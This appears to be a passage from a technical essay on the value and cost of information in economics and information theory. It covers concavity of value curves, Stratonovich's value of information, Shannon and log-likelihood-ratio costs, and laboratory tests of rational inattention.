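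The theorem requires finitely many actions. The forecaster with the Brier penalty, who can report any probability, gains exactly h from every experiment of amount h, so the best and worst curves are the same straight line. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (Kamatsuka, Yoshida and Matsushima, 2022) gives two cases of this kind, squared error measured by the fall in variance and the logarithmic score measured by Shannon information. When the measure is built from the decision itself, as in the second section, all experiments with the same amount of information have the same value. For any other decision, the gap between the two curves shows how much the value can vary among such experiments.

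### What the convex transformation assumes

Whitmeyer's φ has to be convex, and this assumption does real work. Suppose the machine buyer measures information by the standard deviation of the posterior, k = √h, instead of the variance. The best experiments are the same as before and so are their values, but the best-case curve is now

√(k² + 0.04) − 0.2.

This curve has zero slope at k = 0 and is convex throughout, so returns increase even though the buyer always gets the best possible experiment. The first 0.1 units are worth 0.024, the second 0.059, the third 0.078 and the fourth 0.087. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on the unit as well as on who selects the experiment.

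The assumption requires that choosing between two experiments by coin toss never provide more information than the average of the two. The standard deviation violates it by assigning an even chance of full revelation more than half the information of full revelation. The second section gave a reason to prefer the variance, which assigns it exactly half, but a supplier may still charge by another measure.

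Two of the four labels for the spring readings in the fifth section meet the same requirement. If h is the share of the initial variance that a reading removes, precision is h/(1 − h) and Shannon information is −½ ln(1 − h), and both are convex in h. Correlation is √h and signal strength is √(h/(1 − h)), and neither is convex. Only the two convex labels gave diminishing returns from the start.

The unit affects demand here too. At a price of c per unit of h, the machine buyer who can choose any experiment buys 1/(4c²) − 0.04 units for prices between 1 and 2.5, so demand falls smoothly to zero as the price rises. At a price per unit of k, the same buyer buys full revelation below 0.65 and nothing above that price.

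Kamatsuka and colleagues find the same division among measures from information theory. If the measure is convex in the probabilities of the signals, the best-case value is concave. If it is only quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture never contains more information than the more informative of its two components, they can guarantee only that the value is quasiconcave. Every value curve is quasiconcave, so this does not show whether returns diminish.

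Arimoto's mutual information of order infinity, R, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which an experiment raises the chance of guessing the state correctly. The machine buyer who always declines takes the right action with probability 0.7, and an experiment worth v raises this to 0.7 + v. The value is therefore 0.7 × (2^R − 1), which is convex in R. The first quarter of a unit is worth 0.132 and the second 0.158. All experiments with the same R have the same value to this buyer, so choosing a different one can't produce diminishing returns.

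*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) makes the stronger claim that the concave shape follows from the linearity of expected utility alone, however information is defined. The standard deviation example shows that this can't hold for every definition. Belavkin's proof relies on a technical condition about the sets of experiments that a given amount of information allows and the convex envelope of the measure, and the standard deviation does not satisfy that condition.

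The paper also describes a lower curve, which is convex and falls as information increases. This curve minimises over actions as well as experiments, while Whitmeyer's worst case minimises only over experiments. On the lower curve, a fully informed buyer buys every bad machine and no good one, for an expected payoff of −0.7. In Whitmeyer's worst case, full information is still worth 0.3.

### Stratonovich's value of information

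The best-case curve for Shannon information is much older than Whitmeyer's theorem. The Russian physicist Ruslan Stratonovich introduced it in 1965 and developed it in a 1975 book, published in English as *Theory of Information and its Value* (Stratonovich, 2020). He defined the value of an amount I as the highest expected payoff attainable with at most I units of Shannon information, minus the payoff with none. Kamatsuka and colleagues say this work does not seem to be widely known.

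For two states and two actions there is a closed formula, which Belavkin (2024), in *Data, Information and its Value*, derives when both kinds of mistake cost the same. Write H(x) for the entropy of a belief x in bits. The machine buyer makes a mistake with probability 0.3 without information, and with probability 0.3 − v when information is worth v. The least information that can achieve this is

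I = H(0.3) − H(0.3 − v).

The best experiments are the same as under squared distance, but the amount of information assigned to each one is different. For a given overall chance of a mistake, the remaining entropy is highest when every signal leaves the same chance of a mistake, which again puts the posteriors at equal distances from 0.5. The first quarter of a bit is worth 0.141, the second 0.085 and the third 0.056. The last 0.13 bits, which make the buyer certain, are worth 0.018.

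The slope of the curve is the marginal value of information. Per nat, it equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the odds that the chosen action is right here. These odds start at 7 to 3, so the marginal value starts at 1.18 per nat, or 0.82 per bit. It falls to zero as the decision maker approaches certainty.

The chance of guessing the state wrongly is at most half the remaining entropy in bits, an inequality that Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, trace to several researchers in the 1960s and 1970s. Experiments whose posterior probabilities are all 0, 0.5 or 1 reach this maximum error, so they give the least value for a given amount of information. For the machine buyer, the worst experiment is worth nothing up to 0.28 bits, and beyond that its value rises by 0.5 per bit.

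Limiting the number of possible signals can narrow the range. Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, find a tighter upper limit on the chance of a mistake when the experiment gives only a yes-or-no prediction. If 0.4 bits of uncertainty remain, this buyer can have a 20% chance of a mistake after an experiment with three signals, but at most 14% after one with two.

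*The Value of Information and Circular Settings* (Behringer and Belavkin, 2023) recommends Stratonovich's definition to economists partly because it avoids the nonconcavity that worried Radner and Stiglitz. The definition avoids it by matching each number of bits with the experiment that best suits the decision. This does not help a buyer whose mechanic sells only symmetric tests. The first 0.10 bits from that mechanic are worth nothing, while the best experiment with 0.10 bits is worth 0.068.

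### The connection with data compression

Engineers face the same trade-off when they compress an image without losing too much quality. *Rate-distortion theory* is the branch of information theory that studies this trade-off. The rate-distortion function gives the least information needed to keep the average error within a given limit. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) points out that its inverse is the distortion-rate function, which gives the least average error possible with a given amount of information. If the error is the loss from a decision, Stratonovich's value is the loss without information minus the distortion-rate function.

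*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which applies the theory to a consumer, explains that for a normally distributed unknown and squared error, each halving of the tolerated error takes another half bit. With an initial variance of 1 and I bits, the lowest possible error is 2^(−2I). The spring laboratory reaches exactly this error with its ordinary readings, so no other experiment with the same number of bits would achieve a lower error. The increasing returns to signal strength and correlation in that example came entirely from the unit of measurement. For the machine buyer with a symmetric test, increasing returns come from both the unit and the choice of test.

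When there are several unknowns, the best experiment may ignore some of them. Suppose two independent normal quantities have variances of 4 and 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The first bit should go entirely to the more uncertain quantity, which cuts its variance from 4 to 1 and is worth 3. The same bit would be worth only 0.75 if it went to the other quantity. The two variances are now equal, so the decision-maker should divide further bits evenly between the quantities, and the second bit is worth 1.

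### Who chooses the experiment

The best-case curve applies to someone who can tailor the experiment to the decision. Economists make this assumption in models of *rational inattention*, in which a person has limited attention but can direct it at will. Whether people's attention is that flexible is an empirical question. Denti, Marinacci and Montrucchio (2018), in *Rational Inattention and Rate Distortion Theory*, restate the engineers' methods in the terms of these models. According to *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015), a single decision under a limit on Shannon information is a convex optimisation problem, and *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) gives a numerical method for solving such problems.

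An example from Stratonovich's 1965 paper, which Behringer and Belavkin extend, shows how restrictive the assumption can be. A taxi driver waits at one of eight points on a ring road. A passenger is equally likely to appear at any of them, and the driver's loss is the distance to the passenger. Without information, the average loss is 2. A message that reveals which half of the ring the passenger will be on contains 1 bit and cuts the average loss to 1.

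The best experiment with 1 bit of Shannon information cuts the cost to 0.64, so it is worth 1.36 instead of 1. It recommends one of the eight points, which is exactly right 53% of the time, one point off 33% of the time, and further off otherwise. A dispatcher who can send only one yes-or-no message can't transmit this recommendation, because it has eight possible values. Stratonovich proved that the advantage of Shannon's measure over a cap on the number of messages disappears asymptotically. In rate-distortion theory, one approaches the asymptotic result by encoding a long series of cases together, which is realistic for a firm that handles thousands of fares but not for a driver with a single trip.

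In other cases a supplier tailors the information. Kamatsuka and colleagues consider a curator who holds private data and wants to publish something useful while limiting how much an eavesdropper can learn. If the curator knows which decision the user faces, the best policy is to work out a recommended action, with some deliberate randomness, and publish only that. The machine buyer, for example, would be told only "buy" or "decline". More generally, Kamatsuka and colleagues prove that the best experiment for a single decision never needs more signals than there are actions.

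The curator has to know the user's stakes, because the best test for one user may be useless to another. At h = 0.06, the best test for the first machine buyer has posteriors of 0.18 and 0.82. The second buyer, who gains 6 from a good machine and loses 1 on a bad one, buys at any belief above 0.14, so this test is worth nothing to them. Their best test with the same amount of information is the lenient one, which is the worst for the first buyer. It identifies four machines in ten as certainly bad and saves the second buyer 0.4 on average.

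A seller whose interests oppose the buyer's can exploit this. If a rule required sellers to disclose at least 0.06 units of information about each machine, a seller facing the second buyer could comply by using the test designed for the first. The second buyer would still buy every machine, so the disclosure would be worth nothing to them.

Many buyers can get only the tests that existing instruments can perform, from a supplier who is neither helpful nor hostile. Their value curve lies between the two extremes, and its shape depends on the technology. A mechanic who can look for a defect that only bad machines have will sell something like the lenient test, and one who can look for a part that only good machines have will sell the strict test. For the first machine buyer, the strict test is worth h/(0.49 + h), which has diminishing returns and is never far below the best possible value,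 even though the test isn't tailored to this buyer.

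## Measuring information by what it costs to obtain

The time, money or effort that a test takes is another possible measure of how much information it contains, but it doesn't measure the test's benefit to the buyer. A buyer who is 99% sure that a machine is bad has little use for a mechanic's 80% accurate test. Both squared distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence assign the test a tiny amount of information because it will hardly change the buyer's belief. But the mechanic needs an hour for the inspection, and charges for it, whatever the buyer believes.

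A measure of cost need not be valid in Frankel and Kamenica's sense, which requires it to equal the value of news in some decision. Valid measures give two pieces of evidence the same expected total in either order, but the cost of obtaining them can depend on which comes first. For instance, a mechanic who starts with the road test has to let the engine cool before testing a cold start. Certainty also has a finite value when the stakes are limited, but it may be impossible to obtain however much one spends.

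At a single prior, measures of cost and benefit can still look the same. In *Cardinal Representations of Information*, Mensch (2018) considers rankings of experiments that obey the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed for choices between gambles. The central axiom, independence, requires that if experiment A ranks above B, then a coin toss between A and C ranks above the same coin toss between B and C. Mensch adds continuity, indifference to randomisation and agreement with the Blackwell order. Any such ranking can represent an increasing cost of information or, for a given prior, either the expected payoff in some decision problem or the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Costs and benefits differ when the prior changes or when somebody combines experiments.

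### Shannon cost and its relatives

The rational inattention models mentioned in the previous section follow Christopher Sims, who introduced Shannon information into economics in 2003 as a measure of the cost of attention. In these models, an experiment costs κ times its Shannon information, where κ is the cost per unit of information.

This formula makes a sharp prediction. Suppose two states are equally likely and a person wins a prize r for guessing the right one. Raising the accuracy a of the guess slightly brings r per unit of accuracy and costs κ ln(a/(1 − a)). The best accuracy makes these equal, so

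ln(a/(1 − a)) = r/κ.

Doubling the prize therefore squares the odds of being right. If someone is right twice as often as wrong when the prize is $5, they should be right four times as often as wrong when it is $10.

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy study a wider class of costs, called *uniformly posterior separable*, in which any concave measure of uncertainty can replace entropy. These costs add up over successive steps because the uncertainty left after one step is the starting uncertainty for the next, so it cancels from the total. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) proves that, given one other axiom, only costs in this class add up this way.

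Within the class, a further axiom singles out Shannon cost. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, call it *invariance under compression*. It requires that behaviour stay the same when states are merged or split, provided each action has the same payoff in all of them. Under this axiom, a user who needs to know only whether a connection can carry video should make mistakes equally often at 10 and 100 megabytes per second, since both speeds are sufficient.

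### Running the same test twice

Under Shannon cost, a second use of the same test can cost less than the first, even though costs add up over successive steps. With a prior of 0.5, one use of an 80% accurate test provides 0.278 bits. The second use starts from a belief of 0.8 or 0.2 and adds only 0.182 bits, for a total of 0.461. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, point out that an unlimited number of uses, which would reveal the state for certain, costs only 3.6 times as much as one use. Shannon cost is therefore a poor description of what a company spends when it pays for each test.

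They propose four axioms for the cost of producing information:

1. Experiments that are equally good for every decision-maker cost the same.
2. Two experiments whose results are independent given the state cost the sum of their separate costs.
3. An experiment that works with probability α, and otherwise produces nothing, costs α times as much as one that always works.
4. Cost changes continuously with the experiment, in a technical sense.

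Only one family of formulas satisfies all four. For every ordered pair of states i and j, take the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the signal probabilities in state i and those in state j, multiply it by a coefficient βᵢⱼ, and add up the results:

cost = Σ βᵢⱼ × Σ P(s in state i) × log(P(s in state i)/P(s in state j)).

The inner sum runs over the signals s. The full expression is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, and βᵢⱼ is the cost per unit of evidence against state j when state i is true.

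In the 80% test, a good machine is four times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass is 2 bits of evidence for "good" and a fail is 2 bits against. If the machine is good, the expected evidence for "good" is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. If it is bad, the expected evidence for "bad" is also 1.2 bits. The cost formula does not include the prior, and with both coefficients equal to ½, the test costs 1.2. Two independent uses cost exactly 2.4, because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply and their logarithms therefore add.

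| Uses of the 80% test | Shannon bits, prior 0.5 | Shannon bits, prior 0.01 | Log-likelihood-ratio cost, any prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.023 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.071 | 12 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.081 | unlimited |

The same test provides about 23 times as much Shannon information at a prior of 0.5 as at 0.01. When one state is very unlikely, the Shannon information in a test is roughly the probability of that state multiplied by the divergence, here 0.01 × 1.2. This is also why, at the lower prior, two uses provide almost twice as much information as one.

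Liang notes that every cost that averages a divergence over the posteriors satisfies the third axiom. Shannon cost fails the second. Pomatto and colleagues defend the second axiom with the example of a company that telephones customers to learn about demand and pays ten times as much for 100 calls as for 10. They concede that the axiom suits some applications better than others, since it fails when fixed costs are large. Their formula gives an infinite cost to any experiment that sometimes proves which state is the true one, so they exclude such experiments, including ones like S, which appeared in the third section.

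The log-likelihood-ratio cost is not a valid measure of information. At a given prior, it equals the expected change in a function of the belief, but that function's second derivative depends on the prior, so the cost fails Frankel and Kamenica's quick check.

The choice of cost measure affects how quickly returns to information diminish. For somebody who wins a prize of 1 for guessing correctly between two equally likely states, going from 80% to 90% accuracy is worth 0.10, and going from 90% to 99% is worth 0.09. From the first improvement to the second, the value per unit of information falls by about 40% in Shannon bits and by 70% on the log-likelihood-ratio measure, because the latter rises much faster as accuracy approaches 100%.

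### Telling similar states apart

Shannon information also does not depend on how similar the states are, as the fourth section showed with a connection whose speed is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100.

Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed costs that take similarity into account. They assign states to overlapping *neighbourhoods* and charge for the information an experiment provides within each one. As Dean and Neligh set out the version with entropy, the cost is the sum, over neighbourhoods, of

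κ × (prior probability of the neighbourhood) × (expected fall in entropy for someone who knows that the state is in it),

where κ can differ between neighbourhoods. Suppose the neighbourhoods are {1, 10} and {10, 100}, each with a prior probability of 2/3 and a κ of 1. Asking whether the speed is 100 separates the states only in the second neighbourhood, so it costs 2/3. Asking whether it is 1 also costs 2/3. Asking whether it is 10 separates the states in both, so it costs 4/3. Hébert and Woodford support this family with a model of gradual learning, in which a person's belief moves continuously and the person controls how fast it moves in each direction.

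The coefficients of the log-likelihood-ratio cost reflect how similar the states are. When the states are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues assume that the difficulty of separating two states depends only on the distance between them, and that a measurement with a standard normal error costs the same whatever values the state can take. The coefficients must then be proportional to 1/distance². They illustrate this with income per head, which might be any whole number of dollars from 20,000 to 80,000. Finding out whether it is even costs about 6,700 times as much as finding out, with the same accuracy, whether it is above 50,000. Under Shannon cost and a uniform prior, the two questions cost the same.

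With these coefficients, the cost of a normal reading is proportional to its precision. This amounts to a constant price per reading, under which the spring laboratory's demand was smooth.

When the cost depends on distances, the scale of the unknown matters again. Suppose tests that are 80% accurate answer the questions about the connection's speed. On the logarithmic scale, asking "is it 1?" costs the same as asking "is it 100?", but on the scale of megabytes per second, asking "is it 1?" costs 55 times as much. The logarithmic scale is right for an instrument whose typical error is a fixed percentage of the speed, and the ordinary scale is right for one whose typical error is a fixed number of megabytes per second.

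Coefficients can also differ by direction. Pomatto and colleagues use Karl Popper's example of the claim that all swans are white. One experiment has a 1% chance of finding a non-white swan if there is one. A second has a 1% chance of producing near-proof that all swans are white if they are. In each case, the same result has a 0.01% chance of appearing in the other state. Anyone can run the first experiment by looking at the sky, but it is hard to imagine how to run the second. If the only positive coefficient is the one for evidence gathered when all swans are white, the second experiment costs almost four times as much as the first, and the ratio grows without limit as the chance of a result shrinks. Shannon cost at a prior of 0.5 is the same for both.

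### Should the cost depend on the prior?

Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, object to Shannon cost because, in many cases, costs calculated from posteriors are inconsistent with any underlying price list for experiments. A price list gives each experiment one price, whatever the decision maker's prior. But the Shannon cost of any experiment tends to zero as the prior approaches certainty, so a price that is the same at every prior would have to be zero. The same reasoning rules out every other uniformly posterior separable cost that uses a bounded measure of uncertainty, except one that makes all information free.

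This makes no practical difference for a single person with a fixed prior, but it matters in games, where beliefs depend on what other players are expected to do. In the working-paper version, Denti and colleagues discuss a bargaining game by Doron Ravid. A seller offers a good that is worth $100 to the buyer, in a contract so complicated that checking the price takes effort. Suppose the buyer is certain that the price is $40. The buyer's belief then has zero entropy, so every way of checking the contract has zero Shannon cost. The buyer can check the price, accept $40 and refuse anything else, so the seller's best response is to ask for $40. The same argument supports any price up to $100, so the theory predicts almost nothing.

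If checking has a positive cost at every belief, these outcomes no longer arise. A buyer who was sure to buy would have no reason to pay for a check, so the seller would ask for the highest possible price, and the buyer would do better to refuse. Denti and colleagues conclude that trade must sometimes fail. They also find that, if any trade occurs, the seller sometimes asks for less than $100 and sometimes for more, and the buyer gains on average. Ravid had recovered predictions under Shannon cost by requiring the buyer's plan to hold up when the seller makes small mistakes. Denti and colleagues reach their results without this requirement.

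They repair this by calculating the cost at one fixed reference prior, such as equal probabilities, whatever the person believes. The 80% test would then always count as 0.278 bits. Two uses would still count as 0.461 bits, less than twice as much, so the cost would no longer depend on the person's prior but would still not be additive over independent tests.

One reply is that Sims was describing the effort of processing information rather than the cost of producing it. Pomatto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a newspaper. A reader who expects a headline can plausibly take it in with less effort, but that expectation does not reduce the reporters' expenses. Liang similarly expects market prices and physical production costs not to depend on the prior. By that standard, the mechanic's fee should not depend on the prior, but the buyer's effort in understanding the report may.

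Another reply is based on learning in steps. Suppose a buyer pays a fixed fee for each use of the 80% test and stops when their belief reaches 1/17 or 16/17. From a prior of 0.5, this happens when one verdict is ahead by two, which takes 2.9 tests on average. From a prior of 0.8, it takes 1.9 tests on average. The expected cost of reaching the same two posteriors therefore depends on the prior, even though the fee per test is fixed.

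Denti and colleagues accept this kind of dependence but reject a cost that vanishes as the prior approaches certainty. Learning in steps does not produce such a cost when each test has a fixed cost, because anyone who gathers evidence must run at least one test. Several economists have derived Shannon cost from gradual learning, but Denti and colleagues reply that these derivations let the cost of each small step vary arbitrarily with the learner's belief.

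The stepwise example also shows where the two approaches overlap. The average number of tests equals the expected rise in (2p − 1) log₂(p/(1 − p)) divided by 1.2, where p is the belief. This is a uniformly posterior separable cost, but the function is unbounded, so the objection does not apply. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) recounts the general result by Pomatto and colleagues that the log-likelihood-ratio formula gives a cost of this kind exactly when each coefficient βᵢⱼ is a constant multiplied by the prior probability of state i. The cost is then an average of the experiment's costs in each state.

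### A family that contains most of the others

Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, define a broad family called *f-information*. They compare the signal probabilities in each state with a benchmark distribution α, which they choose to be as close as possible to all of them:

cost = the minimum over α of Σ α(s) × f(P₁(s)/α(s), …, Pₙ(s)/α(s)).

The sum runs over signals, Pᵢ(s) is the probability of signal s in state i, and f is a nonnegative convex function that equals zero when every ratio is 1. The cost resembles variance, which is the smallest average squared distance from a set of numbers to a single point. If the signals have the same probabilities in every state, α can be set equal to those probabilities, so every ratio is 1 and the cost is zero.

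With a suitable logarithmic f, the result is Shannon information, and α is the overall distribution of signals. Other choices of f give all the costs that average a convex function over the posteriors, including the log-likelihood-ratio cost. The family also contains new costs, such as the one where f is the prior-weighted average of (ratio − 1)². At a prior of 0.5, the benchmark for the 80% test is an even chance of a pass, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and the cost is 0.36. At a prior of 0.01, the cost is 0.022. The best benchmark then passes 21.2% of machines, while the test passes 20.6%, so this cost is not an average of a convex function over the posteriors.

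No axiom yet singles out the family. Bloedel and colleagues show that its members respect the Blackwell order, assign zero cost to uninformative experiments, and are convex, but they leave for later work a full description of the behaviour it allows. The family is appealing because it is flexible. Changing f changes how strongly people respond to larger prizes, and one version groups similar states into nests, so that a person first learns which nest contains the true state and then learns about the states inside it.

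### Which cost fits behaviour?

Dean and Neligh tested several of these costs in four laboratory experiments with students. The students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so the students could have counted the balls to be certain, but very few did.

In an experiment with 28 people, Dean and Neligh tested whether people choose how carefully to look. At first, participants could take a sure payment or a risky option that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other. The researchers then added a third option that made it worthwhile to find out the state. In the state where the risky option paid more than the sure payment, the share of people who chose it rose from 28% to 56%. If attention were fixed, the new option could have drawn people away from the original two, but it could not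 have raised this share.

The test of incentives involved 52 people. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and a correct answer raised the chance of winning $40 by between 5 and 95 percentage points. Each person did the task 50 times at each of four reward levels. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The choices of 81% of participants were consistent with some cost of information, because their accuracy did not fall significantly as rewards rose and they made sensible use of what they learned.

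Shannon cost predicts a far stronger response. An accuracy of 67% when playing for 5 points implies a κ of about 7, and a person with that κ should make about one mistake in 700,000 trials when playing for 95 points. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, fitted to the same 67%, predicts 98% accuracy, which is less extreme but still much too high.

Dean and Neligh found that individuals' accuracy can rise with rewards more slowly than Shannon cost predicts. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and significantly too quickly in 8. Pooling people with different costs can also make the average response look too slow, but these comparisons were within individuals.

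Raising Shannon information to a power fits much better. The estimated exponent is 4.2, so doubling the number of bits makes the cost almost 19 times as high. The transformation is convex, so Whitmeyer's result about diminishing returns to the best experiments still applies. A generalised form of entropy with one extra parameter fits equally well.

A third experiment, with 54 people and a $10 reward, varied the prior. Under any uniformly posterior separable cost, the prior affects the cost only through an amount that the person cannot change. If the prior moves from 0.5 to 0.6, people should therefore keep aiming for the same posteriors, as long as these can still average to the new prior. Otherwise they should stop looking and always choose the likelier answer. The evidence was mixed. Among those who should have stopped looking, about 30% always chose the likelier answer, compared with 0%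 to 13% of the others. For those who should have continued, only one of six comparisons showed a significant change in the posteriors.

The remaining experiment, with 23 people, tested whether similar states are harder to tell apart. The number of red balls varied around 50, and people had to say which side of the threshold the number was on. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from the threshold, whereas Shannon cost predicts the same accuracy at 51 as at 60.

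The table compares the fits. The score is the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and lower is better.

| Cost | Incentives | Similar states | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Shannon with neighbourhoods | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| Power of Shannon, with neighbourhoods | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Generalised entropy, with neighbourhoods | 42 | 315 | 624 |

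The experiment on incentives had only two states, so neighbourhoods make no difference there. The published article, Dean and Neligh (2023), likewise concludes that the best description allows a more flexible response to rewards and allows some states to be harder to tell apart than others.

*Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) gives testable conditions for a cost to equal an expected fall in uncertainty, and finds the assumption compelling in some experimental situations but not others. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) reanalyzes Dean and Neligh's data on incentives using a different one-parameter family of costs. It lets the overall level of cost vary from person to person but keeps the curvature the same for everyone, which addresses the problem of pooling.

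*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) predicts that people should gather less information when they can use a more accurate guess about the state from somebody else, if the cost of information depends only on the posteriors and treats the two states alike. Kim, Ko and Tayawa (2026), in *Costly Information Revealed by Beliefs*, have registered an experiment in which each participant plays 168 rounds of a guessing game over three sessions. The experiment presents the choice of information in two ways to test whether experiments that observe this choice only indirectly are a sound basis for theories about distributions of posteriors.
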